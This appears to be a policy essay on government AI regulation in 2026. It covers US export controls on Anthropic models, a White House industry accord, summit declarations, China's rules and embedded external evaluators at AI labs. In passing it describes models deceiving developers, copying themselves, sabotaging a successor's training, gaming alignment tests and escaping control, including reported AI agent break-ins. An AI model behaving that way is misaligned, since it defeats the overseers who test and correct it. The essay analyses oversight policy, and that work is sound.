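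The administration presents the June controls as an emergency measure. In a Politico report quoted by IAPP, a senior official called them "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

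That would be a sensible use of a short delay, but the timing doesn't fit. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, two days before the first cyber-defence deadlines in Trump's order. By then Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made promises to the government, and DW reports that Lutnick cited the company's commitments as the reason in his letter. Although the restrictions on all three models were temporary, the threat Kessler described has no end date.

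Some critics suspect that the June order against Anthropic was revenge. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it in response. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The request to OpenAI is evidence against this explanation, since OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to wait. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, so the feud may have affected how harshly the government acted.

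Anthropic reportedly had informal approval for Fable 5, which lasted three days. A formal licence would have served the company better, because it could have demanded reasons for losing the licence and appealed to a court. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a statute with transparent and fair procedures. So far, American developers have had some of the burdens of licensing without those procedures.

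### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

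The accord resembles the way large companies check their accounts. A company sets controls on its own work, an internal team monitors whether staff follow them, an outside auditor checks the result, and the board supervises all three. The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies met a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They now have until 31 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that standards for the controls and board reviews will follow in January.

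The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards for the controls they will check. The companies will also hire them, so Haykel's worry about lenient auditors applies here. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. Existing law might provide one, because a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them could face a deception claim like those eight states have brought against OpenAI.

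None of this is licensing, since a signatory can release a model even if its auditor objects. But the accord could cover more of a laboratory's internal work than the June order does. An auditor who examines internal controls might notice that a company tests dangerous agents in a poorly secured environment. A review that starts when a company is preparing to release a model could easily miss that.

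### Misuse, rivalry or loss of control?

| Step | Official rationale | Thing regulated | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Use by foreign military intelligence | Foreigners' access to two models | A letter to one company | A licence requirement, with civil and criminal penalties |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | The release of one model | A White House request | A staggered release |
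| August framework | National security | Closed models | State-of-the-art ability and a security risk | Early government access, if the developer agrees |
| September accord | Model safety | Companies' internal controls | A company's signature | Audits and board oversight |

In the first three rows, the government regulates models and intervenes because of what they can do, as the successor framing would suggest, but its reasons do not come from that framing. In his letter, Lutnick expressed fear that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, a concern about both misuse and rivalry. The June order mentions cyberattacks, theft of American technology and global dominance, but not loss of control, and it refers to AI agents only as tools that criminals use. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety,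 which includes aligning models with human values, to security against outside threats.

The rationale affects which models the government examines. The NSA's benchmark measures cyber ability, so it could miss a model that deceives its developer but is mediocre at hacking. The June controls also let Anthropic keep using Mythos 5 internally, provided that foreign employees had no access to it. Controls meant to prevent a model from escaping would probably have restricted internal use further.

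A product recall is a closer comparison. Anthropic itself objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw. It had to fix a safeguard before it could put the model back on sale, as a carmaker might have to fix a brake. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order rejects an "FDA for AI" yet builds the testing system that such an agency would need. The government's recent actions therefore show that officials can adopt something close to licensing without believing that AI might become humanity's successor.

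### What Congress might do

Several proposals would give the review of models a legal basis. The bipartisan Frontier Act would give oversight to civilian officials. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her name is also on a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with sections on CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The Center for American Progress regards the Frontier Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models and the lack of limits on the president. The Center would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

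These bills, like the Sanders–Casar bill, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections, can then introduce their own versions, but they will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. He has little reason to sign a law that limits an informal power he already uses. A law based on the accord may have better prospects, since the companies have accepted its terms and the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The new majority can hold hearings without the president's agreement and could use them to demand the August framework.

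## How have governments' framings of AI changed since 2023?

Fears of hackers and foreign armies drove Washington's controls on AI models in 2026. In November 2023, at the first international AI Safety Summit, hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park in England, American officials had signed a text that also covered the risk of humans losing control of AI. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A UK government press release traces the danger to deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", and the declaration links these control issues to "alignment with human intent".

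The Bletchley Declaration was a mild version of the successor framing. It did not say that AI might replace humanity, and its signatories promised only to share research and meet again.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit text | Typical phrase | Loss of control | Backed by US | Backed by UK | Backed by China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
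| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "severe risks" | Named, with examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | "open, inclusive, transparent" | Not a theme | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | Not a theme | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Governments used their strongest language about control of AI at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Examples included helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

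The leaders' own text was broader. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Ten countries and the EU signed it.

Sixteen companies went further at Seoul than any government did. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. As written, this is a conditional pause on development as well as sale, but each company set its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promise. The sixteen included Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. California's SB 53 later turned part of the pledge into law by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it,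 but the statute left out the promise not to develop a model if its risks could not be kept below the thresholds.

For the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action". About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The British government complained that the statement did too little on national security.

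India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of its seven themes, which also included skills, science and access to computing power. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, although the US delegation said its government still rejected global governance of AI.

Summit texts are weak evidence of what governments believe, because the host picks the subject and more signatories usually means blander wording. India had good reason to care more about access to AI than about superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that grew out of Bletchley, still covered loss of control in the edition published just before the New Delhi summit.

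### Washington from Biden to the Action Plan

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit began. The first of its eight principles is that AI "must be safe and secure". Most of the order fits the product framing. For example, agencies had to guard against discrimination in housing and develop ways to label AI-generated content.

The exception was a reporting duty for "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models that might pose serious dangers by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Biden imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents demand information from industry. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government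 about their training plans, how they protected the parameters from theft, and what they found when they tried to make the models misbehave. The Commerce Department proposed making this a quarterly report in September 2024 but never finished the rule.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and three days later made it national policy to enhance "America's global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. The plan treats AI as an industry the United States should dominate, and encourages developers to publish open-weight models.

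American policy still addressed loss of control. The plan called for a research programme on interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) and AI control, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from the Commerce Department. It justified the research on grounds of reliability, because nobody can fully predict what a model will do, which makes it hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives depend on it. The plan also included a requirement that institutions with federal funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's approach.

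Abiri argues that the idea of a race with China has become an argument for deregulation, in which governments give up safety rules in return for speed. Abiri considers this a poor trade-off because leads in AI are short-lived. By Abiri's figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. This account fits 2025 well, including a December order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which opens with the same appeal to national security and "dominance across many domains".

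In 2026, however, the race became a reason to intervene. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and an official who sees it that way may want to promote American models at one time and restrict them at another. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made by intervening in particular companies, with few published rules. Trump set up a programme in July 2025 to sell American AI systems abroad, but less than a year later his Commerce Secretary barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that this showed the export strategy no longer mattered to the people making decisions.

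### What does "Super Intelligence" change?

When Trump launched the Action Plan, he said of the word "artificial", "I can't stand it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. He raised the idea of renaming AI again at the United Nations in September 2026, then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". On 29 September, he signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that "super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation.

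The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It doesn't change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The new term covers exactly what federal law already called artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives" (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*).

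That definition covers spam filters, so the US government now counts them as a form of Super Intelligence. It also assumes that people set the objectives, which is nearly the opposite of the successor framing. The order explains the new name in similar terms, describing systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and help Americans achieve things, as a tool would. Many researchers, by contrast, use the word "superintelligence" as a warning.

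Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was instructed to draft a legal definition for Congress within 60 days, by 28 November. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that Kratsios's proposal must also address existing statutory references to AI. If Congress adopted a narrower or wider definition, it could change which systems federal research programmes and standards cover. But Congress seems unlikely to cooperate. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" except for a frontier model at or near real superintelligence.

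Compliance has been inconsistent even inside the government. Giella found a State Department page that promotes an initiative on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to keep the old term. Companies will have to deal with two vocabularies for the same systems, which makes contracts harder to write. This should not mislead courts, because they apply the definition in the relevant statute. But a bill to ban superintelligence may be harder to explain to voters when the president uses the word for a chatbot.

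On 4 December Trump said AI might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". But his government's considered position is the one Kratsios presented to the UN Security Council in September. Wiley reports that he argued against new international structures that could constrain innovation, and pointed to American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses.

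### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British one tests frontier models, often before release, and researches how to make them safer. It depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its research on loss of control did not shrink, although the word "security" could suggest a shift in focus from dangerous machines to dangerous people. Two months after the change, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need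 to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power and getting its own parameters out of a developer's systems. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The work it dropped was mostly on social harms, which belong to the product framing.

The institute's research has no legal force. The Labour government promised in 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025.

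The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to assess foreign models and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. His examples of risks did not include loss of control, and "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for a danger that may leave no time to respond once demonstrated. The Action Plan gave CAISI a part in the research on AI control, but CAISI's public work has given clearer priority to abilities that a person could misuse.

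### China regulates services and plans for control

China had binding rules for generative AI before the EU or the United States. Its Interim Measures took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a company wants to launch a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it first has to assess the chatbot's security and register it with the authorities. Guidance from a national standards committee says how to test it:

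- The company puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

The last test exists partly because a chatbot that won't discuss anything political is a poor product. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Officials call this filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't launch such a service without it. The measures behind this requirement say that content must reflect "core socialist values" and forbid material that threatens state power or national unity, along with discrimination and false information. They have little to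 do with AI escaping control, and they exempt research and internal use that the public cannot reach. Like the EU's AI Act, they are therefore hard to apply to a dangerous model that stays in the laboratory.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible to users, and others are in the file's metadata, where platforms must check for them. This is again a rule about products, meant to protect people who might be fooled.

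China's standards committee addressed loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. The framework lists a risk that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". No American or European statute states the successor framing so bluntly. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, but it may influence technical standards, which in China can become binding in practice, as happened with the chatbot tests.

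China's economic plan presents AI much more like electricity. Under the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and officials are to spread AI through industry, health care and public services. Narayanan and Kapoor would like the emphasis on adoption but doubt the dates. The initiative fits Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies intend. Alibaba's chief executive declared in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

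Abroad, China calls for both human control of AI and wider access to it. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also opposes technological barriers and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, a position that serves China's interests because it is subject to American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The most concrete agreement on control between China and the United States covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. American opposition to new international bodies leaves little room for a broader agreement at present.

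### What the rules actually regulate

The table sorts eleven instruments by the four markers and flags the four instruments that are no longer in force or never had legal force.

| Instrument | Rationale | Object | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 (revoked) | Security, including evasion of control | Models | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government |
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | Banned content, state security | Public services | Launch to the public | Correction or suspension |
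| Seoul company pledges, 2024 (voluntary) | Severe risks | Frontier models | Each company's own threshold | The company stops itself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules, 2024 | Health, safety, rights | Systems for listed uses | Sale or first use | Correction, recall, fines |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules, 2024 | Large-scale harm, including loss of control | Models on the EU market | 10²⁵ operations or a Commission decision | Restriction, recall, fines |
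| EU Product Liability Directive, 2024 | Injury and damage | Products, including software | Harm from a defect | Compensation |
| China's labelling measures, 2025 | Deception | AI-generated content | Generation or publication | Correction, penalties under other laws |
| China's safety framework 2.0, 2025 (voluntary) | Many risks, including loss of control | AI from research to use | None | None |
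| California's SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations | Fines |
| US controls on Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | Foreign military use | Access to two models | A letter | A licence requirement |
| US remote-access chip rule, November 2026 | Weapons, espionage, rivalry | Advanced chips | Significant computing power for listed countries' firms | A licence requirement |

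Most of the binding rules regulate products and services or the companies that make them. The newest American restrictions are based on security concerns. The Chinese government would say the same of its content rules, though it defines security much more broadly. The EU and California have mostly acted for other reasons.

In 2023, the successor framing appeared in governments' declarations but not in their laws. Since then, legislators have begun to write loss of control into law, while summit declarations stopped dwelling on it after Seoul. The preamble to the EU's AI Act repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control.

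Fear of losing control of AI has not led governments to require permission to develop it. Binding rules that mention loss of control require developers to assess the risk, report on it and take precautions they largely choose themselves. The EU can also pull a model from its market, but developers don't need permission to train or release one. The US and Chinese governments did require permission, but they were worried about what people would do with AI or what it might tell them.

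## Which policies hold up under both framings?

Leading advocates of both framings want developers to assess and disclose their risks. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

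The essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen attended, and the group spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and was surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

### What the two camps agree on

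Much of the agreement depends on when "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, equally well but faster and cheaper. Both camps expect AI to be a normal technology until about then. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world. In 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, so even they thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

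The authors want the law to make frontier developers disclose their safety measures. They also want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They would not let current AI systems control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on their own. They also want governments to watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret.

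Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and *AI 2027* concedes that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

### Two reasons for each measure

| Measure | Why a product regulator would want it | Why someone worried about a successor would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety measures | Customers and courts can hold a company to its promises | Outsiders can judge whether a developer could control its next model |
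| Independent audits | Sellers tend to overrate their own products | A developer in a race may overlook signs that a model is deceiving it |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees often learn of defects first | Employees may be the only people who know that a dangerous model exists |
| Government expertise | Officials can test products and coordinate defences | Officials can recognise a loss of control while they can still act |
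| No AI control of critical systems | An unreliable system could cause an accident | A misaligned system could use them to gain power |
| A watch for secret rapid progress | Hospitals and regulators need warning of new abilities | AI could outgrow human control before anyone outside the company knew |

Both camps can therefore support a ban on AI control of critical systems but disagree about how long it should last. *AI 2027* says it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe, so for this camp the ban could end when alignment research succeeds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a job for people, so they have less reason to want the ban to end at all.

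Resilience also means different things to the two camps. A hospital regulator wants backup power so that patients survive a cyberattack. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, wants spare capacity in power, food and medicine partly so that officials would be willing to shut down networks or even the electricity grid to contain an escaped AI. A generator that runs for two days might satisfy the hospital regulator, but whether it is enough for Gruetzemacher's purpose depends on how long the shutdown could last.

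### Auditing a product and auditing a laboratory

The biggest difference is in what "audit" means. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives an example of what a product audit can find. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in tests but didn't help with patients nobody had diagnosed yet. An auditor could find such a failure by testing the finished tool on new patients.

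Frontier models are harder to audit in this way. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release, using the kind of access a customer's software has. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried, so the tests could not measure the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR judged, partly from other information, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

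Even a better test of the finished model would miss some of what someone worried about a successor wants to know. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm while its developer uses it internally, for example by sabotaging its successor's training. The risk also depends on the developer's monitoring and on how staff react to warning signs, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

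The joint essay avoids the choice by calling for audits of AI systems "as they are trained and at the end of training". A legislature could easily require only the audits at the end of training. Those would let an auditor tell a buyer whether the finished model works, but auditing the laboratory requires earlier versions of the model, training records, the model's unedited reasoning and conversations with staff.

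### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In early 2026 METR tried the second kind of audit at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that the companies used internally, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

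Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company compares these outsiders to the examiners who work inside banks.

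OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of those at OpenAI. The details come mainly from EconoTimes, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
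|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | People whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine human control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
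| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

All three evaluators are allowed to tell readers whether the restrictions affected their conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

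Under Transluce's terms, an audit of a laboratory can turn back into an audit of a product. Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will read only about released models. The committee would learn of a dangerous internal model, and it would be up to the committee or the company to tell anyone else.

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That will discourage the employees whom whistleblower laws are meant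 to protect. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

### What METR found, and what it could publish

The joint essay's last measure, monitoring for secret rapid progress, had an early trial at Anthropic. In a public report that August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR read, stated this less firmly, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

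Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then made its own estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

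An outsider thus gave the public a more worrying account than the company had. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. In the spring report, METR had noted hardly any redactions that mattered to its conclusions. This problem will be hard to avoid, because the best evidence that a company has found a faster way to build AI may also show rivals how to do it. By contrast, an auditor who finds that a medical tool misses two-thirds of cases can usually publish the figure without helping a competitor.

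*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its access. The objection about independence looks weaker since METR published its November findings. The objection about METR's lack of power still stands, because a bank can't dismiss its examiner, and nothing in the published terms lets METR stop a training run.

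### Why is there so little binding law?

Legislators can require an audit more easily than they can say what counts as passing it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. An accountant can check a company's claim about its cash against a bank statement. Cotra thinks AI companies do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone could verify as easily, and worries that talk of auditing is premature.

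That is a good reason to delay a pass mark, but it doesn't explain why there is no federal protection for AI whistleblowers or federal duty to disclose. Neither needs new science, and California's SB 53 already contains a version of both. The explanation is probably political. The joint essay supports both measures, but the developers who would have to comply have more influence over Congress than either camp does, and the White House prefers voluntary commitments. Each camp also has other priorities, such as defences for hospitals or a treaty, that the other won't help with. The embedded evaluators may ease the pressure for a law, since companies can point to audits already under way, but they could also make one easier to write. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

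### Would the shared measures be enough?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the shared measures would be useful and fairly cheap but would leave out much of what people need. An audit doesn't fund a hospital's software patches or compensate someone injured by a faulty product. Narayanan and Kapoor would still want better defences and sector regulators, and the joint essay doesn't rule out governments adding them.

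If *AI 2027* is right, the measures would mainly warn people, and somebody would still have to act on the warning. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, so information can lead companies to act without being forced to. A company that expected a rival to overtake it might not slow down. The warning also has to arrive early enough. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models improved as much during METR's 11-week stay as they once would have in about five months.

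The two camps also disagree about whether controls on a powerful system would hold. Gruetzemacher thinks people don't need to outsmart a superintelligence if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits, such as cryptographic locks built into hardware and power switches that only a person can operate. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree. *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

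On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is hard to reconcile with the joint essay's prediction that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

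The case for audits and whistleblower protection doesn't depend on a particular timeline. But in 2025 both camps expected AI to remain a normal technology for several more years, which left time to pass laws and see who was right. Someone who expects that period to end in 2027 has less time than most legislatures take to put a law into effect, and has reason to ask now for the power to slow development. Narayanan and Kapoor would regard that as an extraordinary intervention.

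METR's finding doesn't settle the dispute because it concerns well-specified tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that AI improves fastest at whatever is easiest to measure. They predicted in the joint essay that AI might soon match experts on most existing tests without being able to replace them at work. They also concede there that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The two sides have been working together on measurements that could show which future is coming. Those measurements would now be more useful than another list of shared principles.

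## Can one regime combine the two framings?

A government that goes beyond audits and whistleblower protection soon has to consider measures that one camp or the other thinks are dangerous. It could try to combine measures from both sides, but Narayanan and Kapoor write in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compromise is "unlikely to work".

A government that expects superintelligence would want AI in the hands of a few organisations it can watch. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, that policy strengthens monopolies and leaves everyone dependent on the same few models. A government that expects a normal technology would want powerful AI spread widely, including through open-weight releases, but if it is wrong, it may have released a system nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some attempts at central control would bring closer the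 kind of system they are meant to guard against. For example, a developer might let a chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious, which gives the AI more personal data and more decisions to make.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the warning to beliefs. Each worldview is a connected account of how technology affects society, so anyone who takes pieces from both risks ending up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

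### What exactly would conflict?

The forecast that people will keep control of AI for the foreseeable future contradicts the forecast that they will probably lose it within a few years, but a government can prepare for both without believing either. A farmer can likewise dig drainage ditches and buy drought insurance without expecting a flood and a drought at once. The joint essay in Asterisk makes this hedge easier to defend, because much of the dispute it describes is about when strong AGI will arrive, and a legislator can be unsure about that without contradiction.

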